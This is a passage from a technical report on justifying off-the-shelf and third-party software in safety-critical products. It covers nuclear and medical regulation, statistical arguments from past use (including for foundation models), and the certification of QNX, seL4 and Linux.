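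This works only if the supplier publishes a list of the library's known defects. An empty list can mean that no defects are known or that nobody maintains the list.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate guidance on off-the-shelf software, which it defines as generally available software whose life cycle the device maker does not fully control. The FDA expects the maker to identify the software and its version, explain what it does in the device, describe the tests, list the known defects and analyse the hazards its failure could cause. If a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, the maker should also show that the developer's methods were adequate, usually by auditing the developer. IEC 62304 does not require this for SOUP.

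### Nuclear power in Britain and the United States

Instruments built specially for nuclear plants are becoming harder to buy, and operators increasingly want commercial devices such as pressure sensors, many of which now contain a small computer. Guerra, Arndt and colleagues warn in *Justification of Commercial Industrial Instrumentation and Control Equipment* that a manufacturer can replace an analogue part with a digital one and keep the same part number, since the device still does the same job. If the manufacturer doesn't advertise the change, a plant could install software without knowing it.

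Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects two separate lines of evidence, described in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023). The first is "production excellence", a demonstration that the manufacturer worked to a high standard from the specification to the final tests. For commercial devices, assessors usually compare the manufacturer's work with IEC 61508. The operator has to compensate for any gaps they find. For a minor gap, such as the lack of a formal staff development programme, a review of the staff's qualifications may be enough.

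The second line consists of "independent confidence building measures", in which a team with no connection to the supplier examines the finished product, preferably by different methods. If this team finds many faults, the operator must correct them, go back to the production process, look for similar errors elsewhere and then repeat enough of the independent checks. One line can be somewhat weaker if the other is stronger, but ONR wants both to be sound.

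ONR applies this procedure to any computer-based safety system that an operator expects to fail in fewer than about three in ten demands. Even with the best evidence, it currently accepts no claim that a single system will fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Both lines of evidence already appear in ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), which cites papers from 1991 and 1992 on the software-based protection of the Sizewell B reactor.

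In the United States, parts that a reactor needs for safety, such as those that shut it down, normally come from suppliers with a nuclear quality assurance programme. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also allows ordinary commercial parts that have passed dedication, a process that starts from the item the buyer receives. The NRC then treats them as equivalent to parts from those suppliers (NRC's *Commercial-Grade Dedication*). The manufacturer, the plant operator or a third party can carry out the dedication.

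The central concept is the *critical characteristic*, which eCFR's *§ 21.3 Definitions*, as amended in March 2026, defines as one that, once verified, gives reasonable assurance that the item will perform its safety function. The buyer or a third party verifies these characteristics by inspecting, testing or analysing the delivered item. If necessary, they can also survey the supplier, inspect the item during manufacture or review past performance.

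A bolt's critical characteristics might be its dimensions and strength, which a laboratory can measure. The buyer of a digital pressure sensor can measure its accuracy and response time, but no practical number of tests can prove that its software will never freeze. EPRI, a research institute that works for electricity companies, therefore developed a guideline for digital equipment with a working group from the industry. As the industry association NEI (2017) explains, the guideline adds a third type of critical characteristic, dependability. This depends largely on how the manufacturer developed the product, so the buyer has to examine the development process as well as the delivered item.

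Since November 2022, American buyers have also been able to use IEC 61508 certificates as evidence of dependability. The NRC endorsed this use, with some clarifications, in Regulatory Guide 1.250, announced in the Federal Register (2022). A British operator can use such a certificate too, but ONR counts it as only one of several independent measures and wants to see the evidence behind it.

### When the supplier keeps its code and records

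Manufacturers often treat source code and development records as trade secrets. The consequences differ considerably between the regimes:

| Regime | Without source code | Without development records |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, Route 1 | Possible with a certificate and a safety manual | Possible only if an independent assessor has seen them |
| IEC 61508, Route 2 | Possible, because the argument relies on past use | Release, change and fault records are still necessary |
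| IEC 61508, Route 3 | Hardly possible, because reviews must cover all the code | The integrator has to recreate them |
| ISO/PAS 8926 | The integrator still has to know the structure, interfaces and use of resources | The integrator supplies its own evidence of suitability |
| IEC 62304 | Possible | Possible; the device maker specifies, tests and monitors |
| FDA guidance | Possible | For high-risk devices, the software may be unsuitable if no audit is possible |
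| UK nuclear | Depends on the safety class | The operator has to compensate for the gaps |
| US nuclear | Possible if the buyer can verify every critical characteristic | The same condition applies |

ONR's guide is the most specific about missing source code. It divides systems into three classes, of which class 1 is the most important for safety. In class 3, an operator may justify a device without the code by doing a wider range of other checks, such as additional dynamic tests, which run the software. In class 2, the operator should first make every reasonable attempt to obtain the code, and may then use statistical testing, running the device on a large random sample of realistic inputs. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands with 99% confidence would take about 46,000 tests without a failure. In class 1, ONR's example already includes both statistical testing and analysis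 of the source code, so the tests can't replace the analysis.

The American regulation excludes an item from dedication if its quality depends on checks during manufacture and the buyer therefore cannot verify one of its critical characteristics. Buyers who lack complete design information can still identify the critical characteristics by analysing how the item could fail, a method the NRC describes as effective in its summary of newer EPRI guidance. They then need separate evidence that the item has those characteristics, for example that a sensor will not freeze.

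Guerra and colleagues, who include staff of the British and American regulators, conclude that an assessor cannot complete a justification without sufficient evidence from the manufacturer. They advise plants to consider a manufacturer's willingness to cooperate when choosing a device, to agree in a contract what the manufacturer will disclose, and to reject devices that are clearly too complex to justify. Once an assessor has the information, it can prepare a generic justification for many plants. Each plant then checks its own use against the stated limits, as the integrator of an SEooC does.

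### The proposal to treat machine-learning models as SOUP

In a 2021 paper, Stirbu and colleagues proposed applying the SOUP rules of IEC 62304 to third-party machine-learning models. They noted that a device can include a model as a software library, load it as data at runtime, or call it as a service over a network. In their view, the model is technically SOUP in all three cases, so the device maker should list it as a component, plan its integration and manage its risks.

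They also thought the existing rules were not enough. The model's developer should supply documentation on the input data, the design of the algorithm and the decisions it produces, in enough detail for the device maker to control the risks. If a validation data set is available, the device maker should use it to check that the model works correctly once installed. The device may also need monitoring for bias that develops in use. Checking that the monitoring suits the model may require access to the training data and the model.

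The paper is a short position piece and includes no trial on a real device. It covers prediction models and was written before companies began building products on chatbots and similar general-purpose models. If a model estimates one value from one type of scan, a device maker can specify what the SOUP item must do and how accurately. This is much harder if the model accepts any question in ordinary language.

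Some of the SOUP rules also fit learned models poorly. A defect list normally describes faults that occur under stated conditions and that a later version may correct. A model that misreads 3% of scans has no single fault of this kind, and its developer may not be able to predict which scans it will misread. Static analysis can find memory errors in the program that runs the model, but it cannot find a wrong medical judgement in the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers, because no programming rule distinguishes good weights from bad ones.

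Version control becomes harder when the model is a service. The pump maker in the earlier example could keep version 4.2 of its library until it had assessed version 4.3. A company that calls a model over a network can do the same only if the provider keeps the old version available and announces changes in advance.

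## Past operation as evidence of reliability

Route 2 of IEC 61508 relies on a proven-in-use argument, the claim that a component is reliable enough for a new product because it has worked in earlier ones. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) lists typical cases: commercial software used in a safety system, a product certified to a different standard, and a product moved to a higher integrity level.

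Software can have a failure probability even though a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time. The randomness comes from the program's surroundings, which determine when that input arrives. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) therefore defines the failure probability p as the chance of a wrong result on an input drawn at random from those the program receives in a given use. The mix and frequency of these inputs are the *operating profile*. The same program has a different p in a product with a different profile.

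### How many uses are enough

Suppose a component fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent. The probability of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer who wants confidence 1 − α rules out every p that would have made such a run less likely than α. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = α. Taking logarithms, and using ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, gives the bound

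p ≤ ln(1/α)/n.

At 95% confidence α is 0.05, and ln 20 is about 3, so the bound is 3/n. At 99% it is 4.6/n. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 uses, the engineer needs 30,000 uses without a failure at 95% confidence, or 46,000 at 99%, the figure in ONR's guide. A test bench that runs one test a minute needs about three weeks to run 30,000 tests. If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and the engineer can't discount the failure by correcting the fault, because the corrected program is a new one.

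For software that runs continuously, the evidence is counted in hours of operation instead of uses. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that meeting this requirement still leaves about a one in ten chance that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will suffer such a failure in 30 years, so it is not extravagant. But under the bound, showing that software meets it takes three billion hours without a failure. One computer running day and night would need about 340,000 years to accumulate those hours, and a thousand computers would need about 340.

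Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use a requirement ten times stricter: one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They acknowledge that testing can go much faster if a system rarely receives input. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait with one copy falls to 1.3 years. This doesn't help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. Someone also has to judge whether each answer was right, which can take longer than the test.

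Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a Bayesian calculation, which starts from the observer's prior beliefs. For an observer who starts with none, the chance that software will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A thousand hours of operation without failure give even odds of another thousand. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer needs to have seen a billion already, or to have other very strong reasons to expect them. Finding and fixing faults doesn't close this gap, because the faults that cause errors often are removed first and the rare ones remain. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution.

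Annex D of IEC 61508-7 converts the bound into a table of operating hours. The annex is advisory, and Schäbe and Braband call it controversial. The figures below are for 95% confidence. The third column gives Ladkin and Littlewood's calculations of the hours needed to get just inside the range for each SIL. The last column gives the annex's own figures, as reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022). These correspond to the strict end of the range.

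| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours to enter the range | Failure-free hours in Annex D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 3 billion |

Schäbe and Braband give 300,000 hours for SIL 1. They also cite the railway signalling standard EN 50129, whose 2003 edition recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years of experience for SIL 3 and 4. By the bound, a million hours without failure support a claim of at most three failures per million hours, which is only SIL 1. The remaining confidence needed for SIL 3 or 4 would have to come from the safety analysis and record of changes that EN 50129 also asks for.

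### Conditions

The arithmetic is easy, and Ladkin and Littlewood report that many developers want to "put in the numbers" and read off a SIL. They think this usually fails, because the bound holds only under several conditions:

- **Same version.** Schäbe and Braband say that a component with a corrected bug usually counts as a different component.
- **Same operating profile.** The earlier uses must represent the new one.
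- **Failures noticed and reported.** The records must also show how long each unit was in use, including when it was out of service.
- **Independent uses with a constant failure probability.** One use must not make the next more or less likely to fail.

Schäbe and Braband test the argument from past operation on the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. They estimate that the machines had treated about 50,000 patients before the first accident. Even if each treatment counted as an hour of operation, the total would be a sixth of the hours required for SIL 1. One of the faults appeared only when the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed practice to type that fast. The operating profile therefore changed as the record grew, although the kinds of machine and patient stayed the same.

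Daniels and Tudor dispute the last condition. A program that mishandles 29 February can run for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016 without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. A counter that overflows after 65,535 uses works every time until the next use. A million copies that each run for an hour also provide little evidence about the second hour. Daniels and Tudor accept the statistics for a simple interlock that keeps no memory of earlier inputs, but reject them for most other software.

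Ladkin and Littlewood agree that memory is a problem but think engineers can often deal with it. If a reactor protection system returns to the same initial state after each demand, engineers can treat everything it receives during a demand as one input. This works for the counter if the reset clears it, but not for the leap day, which is a change in the surroundings. Such hidden dependencies are hard to rule out. In one assessment that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, the developer was sure the software did not depend on GPS signals, but it stopped working soon after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

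Aviation is cautious about such records. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, lets an applicant offer product service history for some certification credit. But it warns that developing software to a given level does not establish a failure rate, and it states, in a passage quoted by Daniels and Tudor, that the available prediction methods don't deserve confidence. *Software Service History Handbook*, which Ferrell and Ferrell wrote for the FAA, finds that service history is simple in theory but very difficult in practice, because engineers have to decide how to measure past performance and how relevant it is. Related research for the FAA examines four aspects of a service history: problem reporting, operation, environment and time. The FAA's *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems* (2016) proposes minimum periods of service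 for different assurance levels.

Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on sound development and mathematical proof than on past operation, yet part of their case for DO-178C is an operating record. In nearly 30 years, they write, no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to the standard or its predecessor failed to meet its requirements. This record supports the development process as a whole but doesn't provide a failure rate for the next program.

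### A good record and a new use

How much a change of profile matters depends on which inputs become more common. Sort the inputs into classes, and let wᵢ be the share of uses that fall into class i and pᵢ the failure probability within it. The overall failure probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ.

Suppose the syringe pump's purchased mathematics library fails once in a million calculations at ordinary flow rates and once in 100 at the very low rates used for newborn babies. The numbers are invented:

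| Input class | Failure probability | Share in adult wards | Share in a neonatal ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rates | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 60% |
| Very low rates | 1 in 100 | 0.001% | 40% |

In adult wards, p is about 0.000001 + 0.0000001, or 1.1 failures in a million. A record of 100,000 calculations would have about a 90% chance of containing no failures, and a clean record would support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in 33,000. In the neonatal ward, p is about 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, or one failure in 250. The code is the same and the record from the adult wards is accurate, but on average that record contained only one calculation at a very low rate.

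The formula also helps with a disagreement about how alike the two profiles must be. Schäbe and Braband ask for similar environments, whereas Ladkin and Littlewood insist on identical ones. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software with a maintenance mode that a certain combination of inputs switches on. If the old records never contain this combination and the new product occasionally produces it, the profiles differ in a single input, but the software stops doing its job whenever that input arrives. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, adds that an engineer can't relax the condition slightly and accept slightly lower confidence, because software can behave quite differently on neighbouring inputs. A similar profile is enough if the engineer has separate evidence, which the operating record alone cannot provide, that the inputs that became more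 common don't cause failures.

### The usage record of a foundation model

A foundation model that answers a million requests a day passes the 30,000 uses in the earlier calculation within an hour. A model that starts each conversation afresh also fits the mathematics better than an operating system does in one respect, because it resembles the protection system that resets after each demand. The whole conversation then counts as one input. The mathematics still applies when the model chooses words randomly, since Schäbe and Braband treat random sources inside a program like random inputs from outside. A model that stores memories between conversations loses the advantage of starting afresh.

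But the bound assumes a record with no failures, which heavy use does not guarantee. Bloomfield and Rushby judged in 2025 that AI components were unreliable enough to be a significant source of failure in the systems that use them. For such a component, the record can at best measure an error rate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, points out that large-scale use can make low-probability events eventually certain. At one failure per million uses, ten million uses produce ten failures on average.

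Many errors also go unseen. A user who asks a model for the notice period in a contract may act on a wrong answer and never learn of it. If users notice and report only a share d of the failures, a run of n uses without a complaint supports only

p ≤ ln(1/α)/(dn).

A million uses without a complaint would bound the failure probability at three in a million if users reported every failure, but at three in a thousand if they reported one failure in a thousand. Calculating the bound therefore requires knowing the fraction of failures that users report, and finding that fraction requires checking a sample of the answers that drew no complaint.

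The other conditions are also hard to meet. A provider that retrains a model has made a different component in Schäbe and Braband's sense, and a new filter or new standing instructions can change the model's answers too. Providers also retire versions, so a record may end soon after it becomes useful. Uses are not independent when thousands of people copy the same trick for getting around a model's restrictions, and attackers deliberately look for inputs that make the model fail. Each integrator adds its own instructions, documents and users, which together create a new operating profile.

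A count of past uses does not support a proven-in-use claim for the next product. A provider's usage data can still support narrower claims if the provider has permission to examine them. The provider can find out which kinds of request occur and how often, collect real failures for a list of known defects, and compare two versions on the same requests. It can also put a bound on the failure rate if it draws a random sample of one version's requests, sorts the sample into classes and has qualified people judge every answer.

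Suppose a provider does this for questions about contracts and finds no errors in 3,000 answers about typed contracts and none in 30 about handwritten ones. The bounds are 0.1% and 10%. An integrator whose contracts are 20% handwritten can combine them:

0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.021.

The error probability is then at most about 2%, with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold. Almost all of that 2% comes from the 30 handwritten contracts, so the integrator knows to test more of those. The calculation assumes that handwritten contracts are about as hard in the new product as in the sample. If the new ones are older or in another language, they are a separate class, and the provider's data give no bound for it.

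Newer methods try to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to happen in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a small set of test queries to forecast failures in a set that is often orders of magnitude larger. One example is repeated attempts to get instructions for making chlorine gas. Data from a beta test, in which a limited group of users tries the model before release, can partly correct for differences between test and real queries, but not for changes over time.

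*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies models that always choose the most likely next word, so the only randomness is in the input. One of its methods splits a rare event into a series of levels and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each level from the one before. If one case in ten gets from each level to the next, an event six levels away has a probability of one in a million, and researchers can estimate each of the six factors from a modest sample. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a related idea to the output. Their method repeatedly shifts computation towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in the failure. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models.

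These methods use queries and samples that researchers generate, not logs of past use. They require fewer trials, and the number of trials needed is what put Butler and Finelli's target out of reach. However, each estimate still applies only to the kind of inputs used to produce it. A provider could make those inputs more realistic by drawing them from recent logs. The researchers must also define the failure in advance and be able to recognise it. That is feasible when the failure is giving instructions for making a poison gas, but much harder when it is a wrong notice period in a contract that nobody has checked.

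## Operating systems certified before the product exists

An operating system starts other programs and divides the computer's processor, memory and devices among them. Its supplier usually doesn't know what those programs will do. Heavy use alone can't make up for this, even for Linux, the operating system inside most servers and Android phones. OSADL's *SIL2LinuxMP*, a project description from an association that supports open-source software in industry, rejects a proven-in-use argument for Linux because even a slight change would restart the record of use.

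Suppliers therefore seek certificates for a short list of services. QNX, a division of BlackBerry that makes operating systems for cars, medical devices and other machines, lists scheduling, memory isolation, timing and communication between programs. The requirements come from hazards that could arise in almost any product. For example, QNX's *Safety Certification Terminology* considers a system that becomes dangerous if the operating system takes longer than a time T to respond to a command. The operating system then needs an upper bound on its response time that is below T, which the supplier can establish without knowing what the command does.

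### Freedom from interference

Many products run programs of unequal importance on one computer. In a car, the warning symbols may share a display with the music player. *Freedom from interference* is evidence that a fault in one program cannot disturb another on the same computer. *AUTOSAR Functional Safety Widerspruch* (2014), a German article on car software, explains that this evidence lets developers keep the safety-related part small and separate. Otherwise, they would have to build the music player as rigorously as the warnings. ISO 26262 covers interference through memory, timing and the exchange of information.

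One program can interfere with another by overwriting its data in memory, as when the syringe pump's screen program overwrites the dose. The processor prevents this by checking each memory access against a table of the areas each program may use. Only the operating system can change the table, because only it runs in privileged mode. If the screen program tries to overwrite the dose, the processor blocks the write, and the operating system can stop the screen program while the pump keeps working.

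Timing faults are more varied. *Classic and Adaptive AUTOSAR in MILS terms* lists those in ISO 26262: deadlocks, in which programs wait for each other forever; livelocks, in which they keep reacting to each other without making progress; and mistakes in allocating processor time or synchronising programs. Suppose the pump must correct its motor speed every 10 milliseconds. If the screen program gets stuck in a loop and never releases the processor, the motor runs uncorrected. An operating system that schedules by priority interrupts the screen program whenever the motor program needs to run.

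Giving the motor program priority doesn't help while it is waiting for a record that the screen program has locked. An external watchdog can detect this. According to *AUTOSAR Functional Safety Do they rule each other out* (2014, the English version of the German article), the safety program must reach certain checkpoints in the right order and at the right times, and the watchdog treats any deviation as an error. The pump then needs a safe way to react, such as stopping the motor and sounding an alarm. According to the article, the operating system also inherits the safety program's ASIL because the scheduler can disturb that program.

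Messages between programs can arrive corrupted, late, twice, in the wrong order or not at all. The receiver can detect these faults using a counter and a checksum, as in the steering column lock, and a time limit for each message. Because the two programs do the checking themselves, they depend less on the operating system to deliver messages correctly.

### A small kernel built to the standard

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. QNX uses a *microkernel*, which contains only the most basic functions. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs, so the processor can stop a faulty driver from overwriting the kernel.

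TÜV Rheinland (2015), a German testing company, certified QNX OS for Safety as an SEooC for safety goals up to ASIL D, and for uses up to SIL 3 under IEC 61508. The certificate had several limits:

- Integrators had to observe the conditions in the safety manual.
- It covered only products identical to the one tested. QNX and the testers kept a separate list of approved versions.
- It expired in August 2020, and would have become invalid earlier if the standards behind it had changed.

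Parts of the product can also have different integrity levels. According to an August 2025 QNX brief, version 8.0 has certificates for ASIL D and SIL 3, but some of its C++ code has only reached ASIL B and SIL 1. A separate read-only file system is certified to ASIL B. QNX also sells two variants of a hypervisor, a program that runs several operating systems on one computer. QNX's *About This Document* prohibits using the ordinary variant in safety-related products and allows the safety variant only as its manual specifies.

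QNX says it derived the restrictions in its operating system's safety manual from hazard analyses of the system's components. It also tells manufacturers that they are fully responsible for how their devices behave in the field, even when those devices contain third-party software.

Eclipse S-CORE's *Assumptions of Use* shows how an integrator can start checking such a manual. S-CORE is an open-source software platform for cars, and its developers are compiling a public list of QNX's restrictions. They mark each restriction as valid or invalid for their platform and explain the invalid ones. The draft marks one as invalid because S-CORE has no target hardware, so a company that installs S-CORE in a car would have to check that restriction again. The developers leave out QNX's recommendations because S-CORE does not implement them. Such a list would therefore omit any important condition that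 a supplier words as a recommendation, as Microchip does with its capacitors.

### A kernel with a mathematical proof

seL4 is a microkernel whose developers have proved mathematically that its code meets its specification. Let S be the set of behaviours that the specification allows, C the set of behaviours of the program in the language C, and B the set of behaviours of the compiled program. The proofs show that

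B ⊆ C ⊆ S.

The compiled program therefore does nothing that the specification forbids. Further proofs show that every behaviour in S satisfies three security properties, so the compiled program satisfies them too. Without authorisation, one application can't change another's data (integrity), interfere with its access to resources (availability) or learn its information (confidentiality). The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler was correct. For some processors, the developers have since removed this assumption by checking the compiled program against the C code.

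seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* describes the remaining assumptions:

| Assumption | Reason |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm processors) are correct | They handle entry to and exit from the kernel, and direct access to hardware |
| The hardware works as modelled | A cosmic ray that changes a bit in memory can make the kernel behave differently |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches and address translation correctly | The proofs leave out these functions |
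| About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel correctly | The proofs begin after the kernel has loaded |
| Devices that write directly to memory are absent or behave correctly | Such a device can overwrite the kernel without going through the processor's checks |
| The hardware model includes every way information can leak (confidentiality only) | The developers know this is false, because programs can also leak information through timing |

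The assumption about devices matters most to many integrators. If the pump has a network card that writes directly to memory, the integrator has to formally verify the card's driver for the proofs to carry over. The developers' reasoning about how the kernel itself accesses memory also leaves some room for human error.

The proofs don't cover every version of seL4, and an integrator can configure a verified version badly. For example, two applications aren't isolated if the integrator gives each permission to write to the other's memory. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 does not mean having a verified kernel. The properties above don't include an upper limit on response time. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes proofs for a new scheduler and for a version that runs on several processor cores as work in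 progress.

The seL4 developers report no functional correctness defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed the functional correctness proof in 2009. In the same period, they found defects in unverified versions, including the multicore version, and small defects in every kind of code the proofs leave out. This is the project's own account, but it suggests that the proofs' list of assumptions is a good guide to where faults remain.

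### Early attempts to certify Linux

Linux runs its drivers, file systems and network software inside the kernel, where a faulty driver can overwrite almost anything. The kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and its developers didn't follow a safety standard.

OSADL's SIL2LinuxMP project aimed to certify the Linux kernel, boot loader, basic file system and connection to the C library for SIL 2, but excluded nearly all application programs. Since OSADL had ruled out both compliant development and proven-in-use, it chose a method resembling Route 3 of IEC 61508. The project would first argue that Linux's actual development process was equivalent to a compliant one, and fill any gaps. It would then apply this argument to specific hardware and software, with extra tests. Mc Guire's *OSADL SIL2LinuxMP* also proposed borrowing the idea of a safety element out of context (SEooC) from ISO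 26262, and named TÜV Rheinland as the certifier.

The SIL2LinuxMP project began in April 2015 and hoped to finish the qualification by mid-2017, according to FOSDEM's talk announcement, *GNU/Linux for Safety Related Systems*. Olin (2019) reported in *The Linux Foundation Launches ELISA Project Enabling Linux In Safety-Critical Systems* that the Linux Foundation still saw no clear method for certifying Linux. OSADL's general manager credited SIL2LinuxMP with laying "some groundwork" and welcomed ELISA as its continuation on a larger scale.

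The ELISA (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications) Project develops shared methods, tools and documents, but not a safe version of Linux. It tells companies that its work cannot make their systems safe or relieve them of their legal obligations. Its *Certifying Linux*, which introduces a talk looking back over eight years of such work, describes certification as "still a challenging activity".

Elektrobit, a car software company, and its partner emlix use a separate monitor to supervise the Linux kernel. emlix's *Linux for Safety Applications* reports that TÜV Nord, another German testing company, assessed this approach positively in March 2024 for ASIL B and SIL 2. The monitor resembles the safeguards that Bishop and colleagues recommend around SOUP, because it can catch some kernel failures that the developers cannot rule out.

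### Red Hat's certificate

Red Hat, an American company that sells Linux to businesses, announced in 2021 that it would develop a continuously certified Linux for vehicles. The certification company exida certified it in stages, starting with the mathematics library in June 2024 (exida, *Red Hat Achieves Major Milestone for In-Vehicle Linux w/ Functional Safety Certification*, 2024).

In January 2025, exida certified that ASIL B programs could run on the same chip and operating system as programs with no ASIL. Red Hat's Francis Chow told the news site FOSS Force that this certificate did not yet cover all functions of the kernel and the software around it.

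In May 2025, Red Hat announced that exida had certified Red Hat In-Vehicle Operating System as an SEooC at ASIL B. The certification covered one hardware platform, the Renesas R-Car S4, and Red Hat planned to add a Qualcomm device next. Red Hat also promised customers a safety guidance document with assumptions of use.

Red Hat describes a much broader scope than a microkernel's, including memory management, scheduling, file systems, networking, timers and device drivers from the main Linux source code. Outside the kernel, it covers a few system programs, such as the one that starts and supervises services, and part of the standard C library. Safety programs may use only the certified functions, while other programs may use the full libraries.

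ASIL C and D functions, such as the power steering described earlier with its ASIL D hazard, need evidence beyond this certificate. An integrator who chooses a chip outside the certified list would also have to obtain new evidence.

Red Hat planned a full release of the system for the third quarter of 2025, and its product page now describes how the company delivers certified packages. Nissan said in the May announcement that it was working with Red Hat on its next vehicle platform, but the announcement didn't name any car already running the system.

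### Updates and other objections

Certificates tied to one version are a particular problem for Linux, which receives frequent security fixes. If fixes arrived every week and recertification took 90 days, the certified version would be about 13 fixes behind. A carmaker would have to choose between a certified version with known weaknesses and a newer one without a certificate.

Red Hat's approach is to make certification part of each software update. *Functional safety and continuous certification on Linux* presents this as a way to certify updates about as fast as developers normally release them. The company acknowledges that this requires significant engineering effort and may require changes to the ISO 26262 certification process.

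BlackBerry QNX, which sells a competing product, argues that uncertified Linux can overwhelm a development team and that a modular system limits the effects of each change. Red Hat's certificate at least partly addresses the first concern, but the second still applies because so much of Linux runs inside the kernel.

exida's Jonathan Moore attributes the remaining opposition to "a few vested interests" and thinks that open collaboration between experts produces better code (Red Hat). But OSADL wants Linux in safety systems and still concluded that two of the usual routes do not fit it. Red Hat describes its method as "novel", and its announcements do not explain how it makes up for development outside a safety standard.

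exida's own notice adds little independent evidence. exida's *Red Hat Reaches Key Milestone in Push to Functional Safety Certification* (2025) repeats most of Red Hat's announcement. It even attributes to Moore a statement that Red Hat's version credits to the head of ETAS, a software company that builds on operating systems like Red Hat's. This looks like an editing mistake and does not cast doubt on the assessment, but readers should not treat the two announcements as separate sources.

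### Why the applications could remain unknown

QNX advertises version 8.0 as a component that integrators can use "independent of the final application context" (QNX). The reason this is plausible lies in the form of the guarantee. For memory, it is roughly:

For every program P and every memory area m that the access table does not open to P, running P leaves m unchanged.

The guarantee covers every program, including faulty ones, so the supplier doesn't need to know which programs the integrator will install. The guarantee also holds whether m contains a drug dose or a song title. The integrator knows what the data mean and fills in the access table. If the integrator gives the screen program access to the dose by mistake, the operating system can meet its guarantee while the pump delivers an overdose.

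AUTOSAR, the partnership behind a widely used family of car software standards, sets similarly general goals for a platform that runs applications of unequal importance. Its *Explanation of Safety Overview* (2022) lists correct execution, configuration, updates and exchange of information. Even such goals can be hard to meet. *Freedom from Interference Challenges for Adaptive Autosar Based Platform* (2025) finds robust protection in AUTOSAR's Classic platform, used for simpler car controllers, but significant challenges in the Adaptive platform, used for more powerful computers.

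QNX's small kernel reached ASIL D, while Red Hat's much broader system reached ASIL B. Breadth may not explain the difference, since there are only two products and QNX also developed its system to the standard from the start. In both cases, the certifier could assess services whose results were clearly right or wrong, such as keeping a program from writing outside its memory.

The company that runs a foundation model can make guarantees of this kind about the computers around it, for example that one customer's data cannot reach another's conversation. But a hospital that buys a model to summarise records also needs the summary to state the correct dose. Guaranteeing that would require defining a correct summary for every possible record, whereas an operating system only has to keep the record intact.

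## Compilers and other development tools

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. It stays on the developers' computers, but its output goes into the product. The seL4 developers therefore had to check their compiled kernel against its C code before they could stop assuming that the compiler was correct.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe a compiler bug in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* using a five-line C function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255. The version of GCC, a widely used free compiler, shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux turned the function into a program that returned "yes". If the same error affected the line in a syringe pump's software that compares the dose with its limit, a reviewer reading the source code would find nothing wrong. A mathematical proof about the source code wouldn't reveal the error either,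 as Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) point out in *CompCert*.

Checking tools cause trouble by missing faults rather than introducing them. If a static analyser overlooks a memory error, developers who trust its report may release the product with the error still in it.

### Grading a tool by its use

ISO 26262 grades tools in two steps, which ZVEI explains in its guideline. Developers first grade *tool impact*. They choose TI1 if they can argue that a malfunction of the tool could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part nor leave one undetected, and TI2 otherwise. They then grade *tool error detection*, their confidence that they would prevent or notice wrong output, as TD1 (high), TD2 (medium) or TD3 (low).

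The result is the *tool confidence level* (TCL). TI1 always gives TCL1. With TI2, the level depends on error detection, with TD1 giving TCL1, TD2 giving TCL2 and TD3 giving TCL3. Despite the name, a higher level means the tool needs more evidence, and a TCL1 tool needs no qualification.

ZVEI's main example is a code generator, which turns a design diagram into C code. It could translate the diagram wrongly, so its impact is TI2. Everything else depends on what happens to the code afterwards:

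| Check on the generated code | Error detection | Confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | TD3 | TCL3 | Needed |
| Tests with the required coverage, reviews and static analysis | TD1 | TCL1 | Not needed |
| A checking tool made for this generator | TD1 | TCL1 | Not needed |
| A second generator, with the two results compared | TD1 | TCL1 | Not needed |

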